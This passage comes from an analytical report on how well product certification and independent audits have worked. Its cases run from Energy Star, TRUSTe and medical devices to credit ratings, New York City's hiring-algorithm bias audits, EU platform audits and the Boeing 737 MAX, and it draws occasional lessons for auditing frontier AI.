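| Independent verification required (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No independent verification required (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |

Both rejected products were in categories where officials checked with an outside laboratory or registry. The air cleaner was the exception in the first row. Officials asked whether it met an ozone safety standard but accepted the company's word. In ISO/IEC terms, most of these "certifications" were declarations by the maker.

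The test shows how easily a dishonest company could get the label, but not how many real products carried it without qualifying. GAO also did not test the checks on products already on sale, and some of those checks worked. For example, after rivals complained about how LG Electronics tested its refrigerators, the Department of Energy eventually ordered the company to remove the label from some of them.

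In September 2009, before GAO published its results, the two agencies behind Energy Star agreed to require tests in accredited laboratories. According to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011), they were still finalising their plans when those results drew wide publicity. Independent certification became compulsory on 1 January 2011. Some manufacturers told GAO that they might take part less in the programme because of the cost.

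ENERGY STAR now also tests products after certifying them. Of the 1,218 models that completed these tests in 2023, it disqualified 74 and reported a compliance rate of 94% (ENERGY STAR, 2024). No comparable figure exists from before the reform, so nobody can say how much the reform improved compliance. But buyers now have a measured failure rate for certified products, which very few certification schemes publish.

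### Websites that displayed a seal

TRUSTe, an American company that began as a non-profit organisation, certified the privacy practices of websites, which could then display its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, asked whether sites with the seal were safer than sites without it. He used a list of about half a million popular sites and safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed.)

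Of the 924 sites on the list with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference persisted when Edelman accounted for a site's traffic and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail the tests.

A seal on a website should increase a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. He attributes this to adverse selection, in which the firms most eager for a certificate are those with something to hide. A site that floods its customers with advertising may gain a lot from a seal that would do little for a well-known retailer.

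TRUSTe disputed an early version of the study, stating on its blog that on average 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first (TRUSTe, 2006). Both statements are compatible with Edelman's result. Suppose that 10 of every 100 applicants are untrustworthy, and that the certifier rejects 12 applicants, including five of the untrustworthy ones. Five of the remaining 88 sites, or 5.7%, would still be untrustworthy, even though screening had lowered the share from 10%. The required changes could also have improved every certified site, and Edelman's comparison would not show it.

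A competing seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only three of its 287 sites on the list were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the rate for uncertified sites. Edelman credits its more detailed review of applicants. However, the difference is too small to be statistically significant, and his estimate for complex sites alone is in the opposite direction, though also not significant. BBBOnLine reviewed applicants slowly and closed the programme to new ones after issuing only a few hundred seals.

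In 1999, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed private seals as an alternative to detailed regulation of online privacy. It later filed a complaint against TRUSTe, in which FTC (2015) alleged that the company had skipped promised annual reviews of certified companies more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe had to pay $200,000, keep fuller records on its children's privacy programme and report on it in more detail. It settled without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014) reports that TRUSTe's chief executive said the missed reviews were less than 10% of the total and most of the clients concerned had a review every other year.

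### Medical devices on two continents

Better evidence for certification comes from medical devices, because American and European authorities have judged many of the same products by different standards. Medical Xpress' *Medical device regulation in the EU and US needs urgent reform* (2016) summarises a comparison published in *The BMJ*. At the time, a device could be sold in the European Union if it performed as its maker intended and was likely to be safe. American regulators generally required more evidence that a high-risk device benefited patients.

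A study examined 309 medical devices, most of them cardiovascular, that received European approval between 2005 and 2010, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Of the devices approved first in Europe, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of those approved first in the United States. After statistical adjustment, the rate of alerts or recalls was 2.9 times as high for the devices approved first in Europe (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2).

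This fits the view that stricter approval keeps more unsafe products off the market. But makers chose where to apply first, and they may have taken their newest and least proven designs to the easier regulator. Those designs could have caused more problems under any rules. Recall figures also leave out the harm to patients who waited longer for a device that worked.

Europe's certificates for medical devices were public, but outsiders could not audit the claims behind them. *The BMJ*'s *Europeans are left to their own devices* reported in 2011 that no public summary explained why a device had received its CE mark. Carl Heneghan and colleagues asked the manufacturers of 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain for details including the clinical data behind the approval. Four manufacturers supplied the information, according to the systematic review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*.

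### When the stricter route has more recalls

Comparing the two American routes gives the opposite result. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices that reached the US market between 2008 and 2017. Only 310 went through premarket approval, which normally requires a clinical trial. The rest took the lighter 510(k) route, which compares a device with an earlier one.

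| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once by the end of 2019 | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Recalled for the gravest class of hazard | 0.8% | 5.2% |

After adjusting for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues found that devices with premarket approval were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of devices cleared through the less strict route, and had 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls. The law sends the riskiest products, such as implantable pacemakers, through premarket approval, and makers and regulators watch them more closely afterwards, so the higher rates don't show that clinical trials make devices more dangerous.

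Earlier researchers had mostly reached the opposite conclusion, sometimes by counting only recalled devices. One such study found that 71% of the most serious recalls involved devices with 510(k) clearance, but these devices make up 99% of the market. Another study counted nearly 6,000 premarket approvals in nine years, probably because it treated each approved modification as a new device, which made recalls look rarer. A 2025 review, *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices*, describes the studies comparing the two routes as inconsistent.

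Figures on AI incidents could mislead in the same way. If a law required certificates only for the most capable models, certified models might well cause more serious incidents than uncertified ones, but that would not prove that certification had failed.

### The long record of aviation

Defenders of certification can point to airliners, which have needed certificates for generations. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that a passenger boarding a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977 had a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying in an accident or attack. Between 2018 and 2022, the risk was 1 in 13.7 million, nearly 40 times lower.

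Certification probably contributed to the improvement, since the rules require engineers to design against failures that earlier crashes exposed. But airliners needed certificates throughout the period, so certification alone cannot explain it. Engines also became more reliable, navigation improved, and new instruments warned pilots of high ground and other aircraft. Airlines changed how crews train and work together, and independent investigators published the causes of accidents. No comparable group of airlines flew uncertified aircraft over the same half-century.

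The record shows that a safe industry can operate under strict certification. This is evidence against the claim that certification must either stop progress or do nothing, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement would have happened without certificates.

### What predicts a factory auditor's findings

Clothing brands and other large buyers hire private auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories follow codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire exits. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), analysed nearly 17,000 such audits to find out what predicts the number of violations auditors report.

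Auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before, and when the factory paid for the audit. Teams with less experience or training also reported fewer, as did all-male teams. These factors describe the auditors or their contract rather than conditions in the factory, which suggests that a clean report depends partly on who conducts the audit and who pays for it.

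If a factory has improved since an auditor's last visit, a new auditor would see that improvement too. The result on payment is less certain. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the others, perhaps because they know they will do well. Short, Toffel and Hugill could adjust only for differences they measured, and they had no second team to check how many violations each factory really had.

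The Gujarat experiment had random assignment and repeat readings but tested its reforms only as a package. Short and colleagues could examine each influence separately. Both studies found that auditors reported more favourably when the inspected firm paid them, and this agreement makes the conclusion more credible than either study does alone.

The finding on repeat visits strengthens the concern about auditors who spend years with one AI developer. A regulator could respond by keeping the same audit firm but changing the people on the team.

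### Auditing the auditors of company accounts

The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of listed US companies, calls an audit deficient only when its inspectors find that the firm issued its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. The opinion may concern the company's accounts or its internal controls over financial reporting.

The PCAOB reported deficiencies of this kind in 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest US firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. A company's accounts can be accurate even when its audit is deficient. For example, an audit is deficient if the auditor never tested whether a warehouse held the stock on the company's books, even if all of it was there.

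The deficiency rates also don't describe all audits, because inspectors choose many cases where they expect problems and usually concentrate on the riskier parts of each one. If a fifth of audits were risky, and half of the risky audits and a tenth of the others were deficient, the overall rate would be 18%, but inspectors who looked only at the risky ones would report 50%. The reported rate can also change from year to year because inspectors become stricter or more lenient.

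The findings are still worrying because auditing is a mature profession with detailed standards, professional examinations and a regulator that can impose fines. The inspectors often found too little evidence in the audit files to support an unqualified opinion, which an investor could not know from reading the opinion alone.

### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is a judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay, with triple-A the highest grade. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. Many pension funds and other investors could buy only securities with high ratings, so the rating largely determined whether a security would sell.

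According to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), by a commission Congress set up to find the causes of the crisis, Moody's rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

The commission blamed flawed computer models, pressure from the banks that paid for the ratings, and the pursuit of market share. It also found that Moody's had devoted too few resources to the work despite record profits, and that public oversight was weak. The commission's members disagreed about the crisis as a whole, but three of the four dissenters also listed failures in credit rating among the essential causes.

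Payment by the rated party cannot fully explain why ratings of mortgage securities were unreliable. Companies had been paying for ratings of their ordinary bonds since the 1970s, and those ratings had remained reasonably informative. Mortgage securities were newer and more complex, and the available data came mostly from years of rising house prices. The securities also came from a small number of banks, each of which could take a great deal of business to another agency. An agency that refused a rating would lose fees immediately, while a mistake might not be discovered for years.

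Frontier AI resembles mortgage securities more than ordinary bonds because there are few developers, their products are new, and there is no track record from which to estimate the probability of the worst outcomes. Finer grades, such as the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, would not help if developers could choose the auditor most likely to give them a high grade.

### Power's argument and the expectation gap

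Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and environmental management. Power argues that auditors cannot examine everything these organisations do, so they examine each organisation's own system for controlling its work. A hospital auditor might check that a committee reviews surgical errors without ever assessing whether the surgeons are making fewer of them.

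Power thought that organisations respond to audits in one of two ways. Some create an office and files to satisfy the auditor while the real work carries on as before, which he called decoupling. In others, the audit changes the work itself as staff come to value what the auditor can measure, which he called colonisation. He also argued that when an audit fails, people usually demand more auditing instead of asking whether auditing can do the job.

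Energy Star before 2011 fits Power's account well. Its online system processed the numbers on the application form but not the product description, even when the product was a gasoline-powered clock. According to Edelman, TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. PCAOB inspectors examine auditors' files, and if Power is right, auditors will respond in part by improving those files.

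Other evidence suggests that the drift to paperwork is not inevitable. Energy Star moved from forms to laboratory tests. Better-trained factory auditors reported more violations, which would be hard to explain if the audits were only a ritual. In Gujarat, honest readings led the worst polluters to reduce their pollution. Power seems to have identified what happens when nobody checks the auditor's work against what was audited, rather than a law that applies to all audits. None of these studies followed daily work inside the inspected organisations, so they provide little evidence about colonisation, the more interesting half of his argument.

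Readers of audit reports often expect more from an audit than it provides, and in 1993 the accounting researcher Brenda Porter divided this expectation gap into three parts by cause. Readers may expect something no auditor could reasonably provide, such as a guarantee that a company will never fail. The auditing standards may require less than readers could reasonably expect, or an auditor may fall short of the standards.

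TRUSTe's record shows two of these causes. Its rules did not limit how much email a site could send, so a site could send users hundreds of messages a week and keep the seal. SiteAdvisor penalised such sites, so Edelman was partly testing what visitors believed the seal meant instead of what TRUSTe had promised to check. He defends this choice by arguing that users treat seals as a general sign of good conduct. TRUSTe also failed to meet its own standards when it skipped the annual reviews. Explaining the seal more clearly might have helped with visitors' misunderstanding of it, but would not have fixed the skipped reviews.

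Energy Star shows how people can infer more from a label than it certifies. Real businesses found two of the fake companies on the Energy Star website and asked to buy their products. They presumably assumed, reasonably, that a company on a government list existed.

### The missing comparison

Counting failures is not enough to show what a certificate or an audit achieved, because one must also know what would have happened without it. Manufacturers recalled 84 of the 310 devices with premarket approval. If 120 of the same devices would have needed recalls after taking the lighter route, the stricter review prevented 36. If 84 would have needed recalls on the lighter route too, the stricter review prevented none. Dubin and colleagues would have recorded the same data in both cases.

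A manufacturer may abandon a dangerous design because it expects the regulator to refuse it, and a small company may abandon a safe one because certification costs too much. No database lists products that were never built, so studies of certified products miss both effects.

Oversight also changes how many failures become known, as it did with the injury logs of inspected workplaces. Unaudited firms may therefore look safer than they are.

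Random assignment, as in the lottery for workplace inspections, deals with most of these problems, but legislators rarely allow it for safety approvals. A new rule that affects some products before others is sometimes the next best option. Energy Star's 2011 reform offered such an opportunity, because makers of compact fluorescent bulbs already needed independent tests while makers of refrigerators did not. The agencies could have bought samples of both products before and after the reform and compared their failure rates. But according to inspectors general cited by GAO, before the reform neither agency had a robust programme for testing products already on sale.

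## Algorithm audits required in New York City and the European Union

Two laws that took effect in 2023 require companies to have automated systems audited every year and to publish results. New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that screens job applicants, and the European Union's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms. Neither law makes a favourable audit a condition of using the system, so both are much closer to auditability than to certification.

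### What New York requires

Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how the tool treats applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 200 men and 200 women apply for a job and the tool advances 100 men and 90 women, the selection rates are 50% and 45%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

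American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 sets no threshold. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies with the law if it publishes the figure, though it may still be liable under other laws against discrimination. Some news outlets described the law as stricter than it is. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes an early headline that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

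The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the rates, the ratios and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It must also tell applicants that it uses such a tool. The city hoped applicants would use this information to decide where to apply, and that employers would choose fairer tools as a result.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers in the autumn of 2023. They searched the websites of 391 employers, many of which had hired Cornell graduates, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers verified audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

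The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, a tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has no tool that needs an audit, or has posted a report that is hard to find.

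Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether this helped its New York applicants depends on how fair the alternative is, and the law does not require an audit of human recruiters.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers may be choosing which results to publish. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors told them that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

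Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad audit results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad results, but they knew of one that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply when they asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool.

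### What 116 audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. New York City keeps no public register of audits, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, with a separate audit for each tool and type of job.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of these audits. An audit can report 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations), so this share can be high even when few ratios are low. If 2.3% of ratios were low, as in the earlier nine in 386, and they were scattered at random, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one.

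Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, the applicants with missing information far outnumbered the rest. The auditor leaves these people out of the ratios. To see how much they could matter, Gerchick and colleagues imagined that all of them belonged to the same group. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and another x applicants are missing, the group's selection rate must lie between:

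> s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

Suppose another 100 people in the example above did not state their sex. With s at 90, n at 200 and x at 100, the selection rate for women could be from 30% to 63%. Dividing by the men's rate of 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.6 and 1.27, while the published audit would report 0.9.

Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both percentages are high enough that a reader should not assume a published ratio of 0.9 is accurate, though neither is an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

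The city lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports did so. In some of them, the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator, so those audits could not measure how the tool treats real people.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports about tools from the vendor HireVue that appeared to share some underlying results. Readers often could not tell how much of the data in a report came from the employer that posted it.

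*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's example of the calculation appears to merge data from different jobs as well as different employers. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women for a warehouse job, and the reverse for an office job. The impact ratio is 0.5 for women in the warehouse and 0.5 for men in the office. In the merged data, 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women advance, so the ratio is 1 for both.

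Using the median can also hide a disparity. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above it, the ratio is 1. But if an employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, they might be 35 men and 15 women, a ratio of 0.43.

### Auditors who supplied their own standards

Auditors did not always calculate the impact ratio the same way. The city defines it so that it can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had compared groups with something other than the most selected group. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires this date.

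The city did not say what would count as a good result, and some auditors filled the gap. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this firm had failed a tool on anything. (Employers would have had little reason to publish one.)

Lam and colleagues (2024), who publish Local Law 144 audit reports themselves, take a more ambitious approach. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* derives criteria for the employer's governance and risk assessment as well as for the statistics. They considered the governance and risk criteria necessary for a rigorous analysis of disparate impact. Their reasoning is sensible, but it means that two employers with a "bias audit" may have been examined very differently.

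### The Comptroller's second check

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law during its first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, though some might not survive a legal challenge.

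The department relied mostly on complaints to find violations elsewhere, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department would have missed many cases even if every call had reached it, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain.

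The department also had an arrangement for technical help from the city's technology office but made little use of it, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). In a review, the Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", and the department agreed to carry out most of the review's recommendations.

The department has since gained staff who could do this work. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September 2026. The department's largest settlement of the year, for $131.5 million, was with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay, so it isn't yet clear how much the new division will do about hiring tools.

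### Yearly audits of large platforms

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union. Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Among other things, the auditor must check whether the platform explains how it recommends content, lets users choose recommendations that do not rely on profiling, and has assessed and reduced "systemic risks" such as harm to children or elections.

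*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) notes that the auditor must reach "a reasonable level of assurance", which is the stronger of the two grades that financial auditors use. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the rules on the auditor's opinion, which must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them. The platform then has a month to adopt the measures or explain why it won't. A negative opinion carries no penalty, but the European Commission can investigate the platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

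The auditor decides how much to check by estimating three kinds of risk, which *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists from the Commission's draft rules on audits. Inherent risk is the chance of a breach if the platform had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the platform's controls would miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor would miss it too. Financial auditors often multiply the three. If the inherent risk is 50% and the control risk is 40%, the chance of a breach that the controls miss is 20%. To bring the overall risk to 5%, the auditor must test enough to miss no more than a quarter of such breaches.

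If the auditor trusts the platform's controls more and puts the control risk at 10%, the overall risk is already 5% before she tests anything. The amount of testing therefore depends heavily on her opinion of the controls, so Power's worry about auditors who examine control systems instead of the work itself is relevant here. Financial auditors can draw on long experience of how often companies misstate their accounts, but nobody has comparable experience of how often recommendation systems breach a law that is only a few years old.

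*Doing Audits Right?* (2025) is about another difficulty, sampling. An auditor can read only a tiny share of what users post. If she checks 300 randomly chosen moderation decisions and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1% by the 3/n limit, or 100,000 errors a day on a platform that makes 10 million decisions daily.

### The first European reports

The platforms published their first reports in late 2024. The accounting firm EY audited Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) compared the reports on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, focusing on the duties on recommendation systems. It proposed strengthening compliance through algorithmic auditing, which tests the system's behaviour directly. The comparison relied on the public versions of the reports. Platforms may remove confidential information from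 these versions, so the Commission can see evidence that outside researchers cannot.

One way to judge the auditors is to compare their opinions with the Commission's later findings. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for the same reason and partly over its advertising archive and the design of its blue check marks. If the auditors had given positive opinions on these duties, that would count heavily against them. No published study seems to make this comparison across the platforms.

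Even a close match between the auditors' findings and the Commission's would be weak evidence that the audits worked. The Commission had opened proceedings against all three companies by April 2024, before their first audits were complete, so the auditors already knew which problems to check for. A better test would be whether auditors report breaches before the Commission raises them.

### Faults that documents can fix

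The two laws differ most in who decides which companies need an audit. The Commission designates the large platforms and publishes their names, so anyone can see whether a report is missing. In New York, employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The city could get closer to the European approach by requiring employers to file a yearly list of their hiring software, with reasons for treating any of it as outside the law. A missing audit would then suggest a violation unless the employer had given such a reason. Employers could still avoid an audit by claiming to give a score less weight than recruiters give it in practice, and only an investigation would reveal that.

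Better documentation could also correct much of what misleads readers of the published ratios. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine disclosures, including the rule for leaving out small groups (New York lets auditors omit groups under 2% of the data). In every case in that paper, the published rate and another figure the auditor had already calculated supported opposite conclusions. The disclosures require no demographic data beyond what the institution already holds, so the proposal would cost little.

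However, disclosure cannot replace data that nobody has. In the earlier example, the auditor might also report that the tool advanced 45 of the 100 applicants of unknown sex. If all 100 were women, the selection rate for women would be 135/300, and the impact ratio would still be 0.9. But if the 45 successful applicants were men and the 55 unsuccessful ones were women, the ratio would be about 0.6. The extra figure helps, but the uncertainty remains until more applicants state their sex or the auditor finds a reliable way to estimate it.

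Some data exists, but auditors cannot get it. Most employers rent their hiring tools from vendors, and New York's law places duties only on employers. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had trouble getting the data they needed. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use the law to illustrate wider problems with access and evidence in AI auditing. A documentation rule could make auditors state what a vendor refused to provide, but obtaining it would require a legal power. The Digital Services Act goes further and requires platforms to give their auditors access to all relevant data and premises.

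Documentation also cannot settle what result is good enough. New York City's rules specify how to calculate a ratio but not what ratio is acceptable. The European Commission's final rules require the platform to give the auditor the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor may criticise them, but the platform has considerable influence over the standard when its duty is as open-ended as reducing the risk to elections. Publishing the benchmarks would let others object to them, but somebody with authority would still have to choose better ones.

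Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, permanent copies of old reports and a standard machine-readable format. These changes would have saved the researchers hundreds of hours, but they would help enforcement less, since New York's department already had 32 audits and apparently missed most of the problems.

### The defence of publication

Nearly everything known about the faults of New York's audits comes from documents that the law required to be made public. Auditors had to report how many applicants were missing from their calculations, so Gerchick and colleagues could calculate what leaving them out might conceal. The Comptroller could show that the city's reviews were poor because his staff could read the same audits. Neither check would have been possible if the scheme had issued only a "bias-free" label. Researchers had this problem when they asked makers of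 recalled medical devices for the evidence behind the CE mark, and almost none supplied it.

This is a good argument for publication, but publication also gives employers a reason to hide bad results or avoid an audit. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered employers guidance on a "safe harbour", which would protect them from liability for what they disclose under a local law. Such protection would probably lead employers to publish more unfavourable audits. But it could also prevent a rejected applicant from using the best available evidence of discrimination, unless legislators limited the protection to employers that fix the problem.

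## Accidents after a certificate or an approved safety case

Researchers who studied New York's hiring audits could see only what employers chose to publish. After a fatal accident, investigators can usually also obtain emails, drafts and test results, and compare them with what the certifier saw. The table lists four cases.

| Case | Favourable document | Who checked | What the check missed |
|---|---|---|---|
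| Boeing 737 MAX (crashes in 2018 and 2019, 346 deaths) | Type certificate | FAA, largely through Boeing's own staff | The danger of flight-control software that had changed during development |
| PIP breast implants (exposed in 2010) | Certificate for the maker's quality system | TÜV Rheinland, a notified body | Industrial silicone, which the maker hid |
| Brumadinho dam (2019, 270 deaths) | Declaration of stability | TÜV SÜD, an inspection company | Possibly nothing: its staff reportedly knew of the weakness |
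| Nimrod XV230 (2006, 14 deaths) | Safety case | Ministry of Defence, with an independent adviser | A fire hazard |

### Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967. The new model's larger engines made it handle badly in some manoeuvres near a stall. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On both fatal flights, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

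*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the history of the MCAS software. Boeing originally designed MCAS to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, managers extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. About three hours after they approved the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it.

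The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessment as MCAS changed. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed regulators of MCAS's wider speed range many times, and that FAA staff had watched the new version in flight tests. Both accounts may be right, because the panel found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not work together.

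Boeing assumed that a pilot would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement within four seconds. The stabiliser moved at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have travelled just over 1 degree by then, which a pilot could overcome. Boeing therefore did not rate the fault as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. But in a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". At 0.27 degrees per second, ten seconds is long enough for the redesigned MCAS to reach its 2.5-degree limit. Boeing recorded the test result in several versions of an internal document but never gave it to the FAA, and no FAA rule required Boeing to do so.

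The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the official guidance on pilot reaction times, and pointed out that test pilots, unlike airline pilots, expect the fault. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, and Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to all of them at once.

In its risk calculation, Boeing also multiplied the chance of an MCAS failure by 1 in 1,000, its assumed chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight range. MCAS could then fail as often as once in 10,000 and still meet the target of 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" failure. The panel objected that the 1 in 1,000 came from guidance for choosing flight tests. Multiplying by it also makes sense only if the failure is less dangerous in the rest of the flight range, but both aircraft crashed minutes after an ordinary takeoff.

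### Delegation and the missed warnings

By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. It had originally kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated one to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017, it stamped the other "rejected" because of errors and delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing.

Boeing employees who acted for the FAA handled MCAS differently. In 2013, one of them agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, after a colleague warned that presenting it as new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". In December 2015, 15 months before certification, another employee with delegated authority asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, the weakness behind both crashes. Boeing's engineers and pilots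 discussed faulty readings at a meeting in June 2016 and decided the system did not need a redesign.

An up-to-date safety assessment that included the ten-second result would have given the FAA good reason to re-examine MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel thought that FAA staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have asked for an "issue paper", a formal record of how Boeing and the agency would resolve a novel question. The 737 MAX had 88 issue papers, but none specifically about MCAS. But someone would still have had to read the assessment with the whole aircraft in mind, and the panel found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few experienced engineers.

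A stricter standard would have helped more directly. A rule requiring MCAS to compare two sensors would not have depended on anyone's estimate of how fast pilots react, and Boeing had already built a version with at least two sensors for an Air Force tanker. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's draft review found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no "noncompliances".

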